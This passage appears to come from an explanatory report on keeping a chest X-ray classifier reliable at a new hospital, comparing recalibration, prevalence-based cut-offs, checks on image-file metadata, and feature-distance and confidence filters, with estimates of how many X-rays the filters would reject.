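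With 326 labels, retraining the last part of the network gave no better AUROC than recalibration. The classifier scored an AUROC of 0.719 on Bangladeshi images that showed only the background, compared with 0.798 on the full images. Some of its apparent skill may therefore come from clues outside the lungs, and recalibration would not correct this. A hospital could repeat the background-only test on its own labelled sample.

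Without labels, a hospital could set the cut-off to match the expected frequency of the disease. If 5% of patients are expected to have it, the classifier flags the 5% of images with the highest scores. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) considers this option for children's pneumonia. It would undo a scanner effect that lowers every score in the same way. However, the hospital would need a reliable estimate of the frequency, and the method would hide a real outbreak because the share of flagged patients could never rise.

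### What the image file already records

Medical image files usually record the view, the patient's age and the scanner's maker. Using these fields, a simple rule can stop a side view or a child's X-ray before it reaches a classifier trained on frontal views of adults. Age is worth checking because *From Adults to Children* cites a pneumonia classifier that was trained on adults and had its AUROC fall from 0.95 to 0.82 in children.

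A hospital can detect some changes more directly from the information recorded with each X-ray than with a learned detector. The detector that Zamzmi and colleagues built flagged 85% of children's X-rays and 15% of adults'. Where the recorded age is correct, a rule based on age would miss no children's X-rays and wrongly flag no adults'. The recorded scanner maker and view can likewise be used to spot a new scanner or a rise in AP views.

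File checks fail when the file is wrong or incomplete. If a knee X-ray is mislabeled as a chest X-ray, a rule that relies on the label will accept it, whereas a feature-distance score will probably flag it. The file also may not mention a pacemaker or a badly positioned patient. How seriously this limits file checks depends on how often file entries are wrong, and there seems to be no published comparison of file checks and learned detectors on the same chest X-rays. It still makes sense to check the file first, because this takes almost no effort, and to use a detector for what the file leaves out.

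### Two filters and the images they reject

A hospital could also use the classifier's output only when an image passes both a feature-distance filter and a confidence filter. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend this combination but tested it only on skin photographs and breast ultrasound, so the benefit for chest X-rays is plausible but unproven.

A hospital can more easily estimate how many X-rays radiologists would have to read without the classifier's help. If each filter rejects 5% of familiar images and the two act independently, together they reject 9.75%, or about 20 of 200 X-rays a day. Stricter independent filters that each reject 25% would together reject about 88 a day. If the filters aren't independent, that number could be anywhere from 50 to 100, depending on how often they reject the same images.

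Those figures are for the training hospital. At a new hospital, the feature filter may reject far more X-rays, whether or not the classifier's diagnoses are wrong. If it flagged 85% of X-rays, as Zamzmi and colleagues' detector did on PadChest, it would reject 170 of the day's 200 before the confidence filter removed any.
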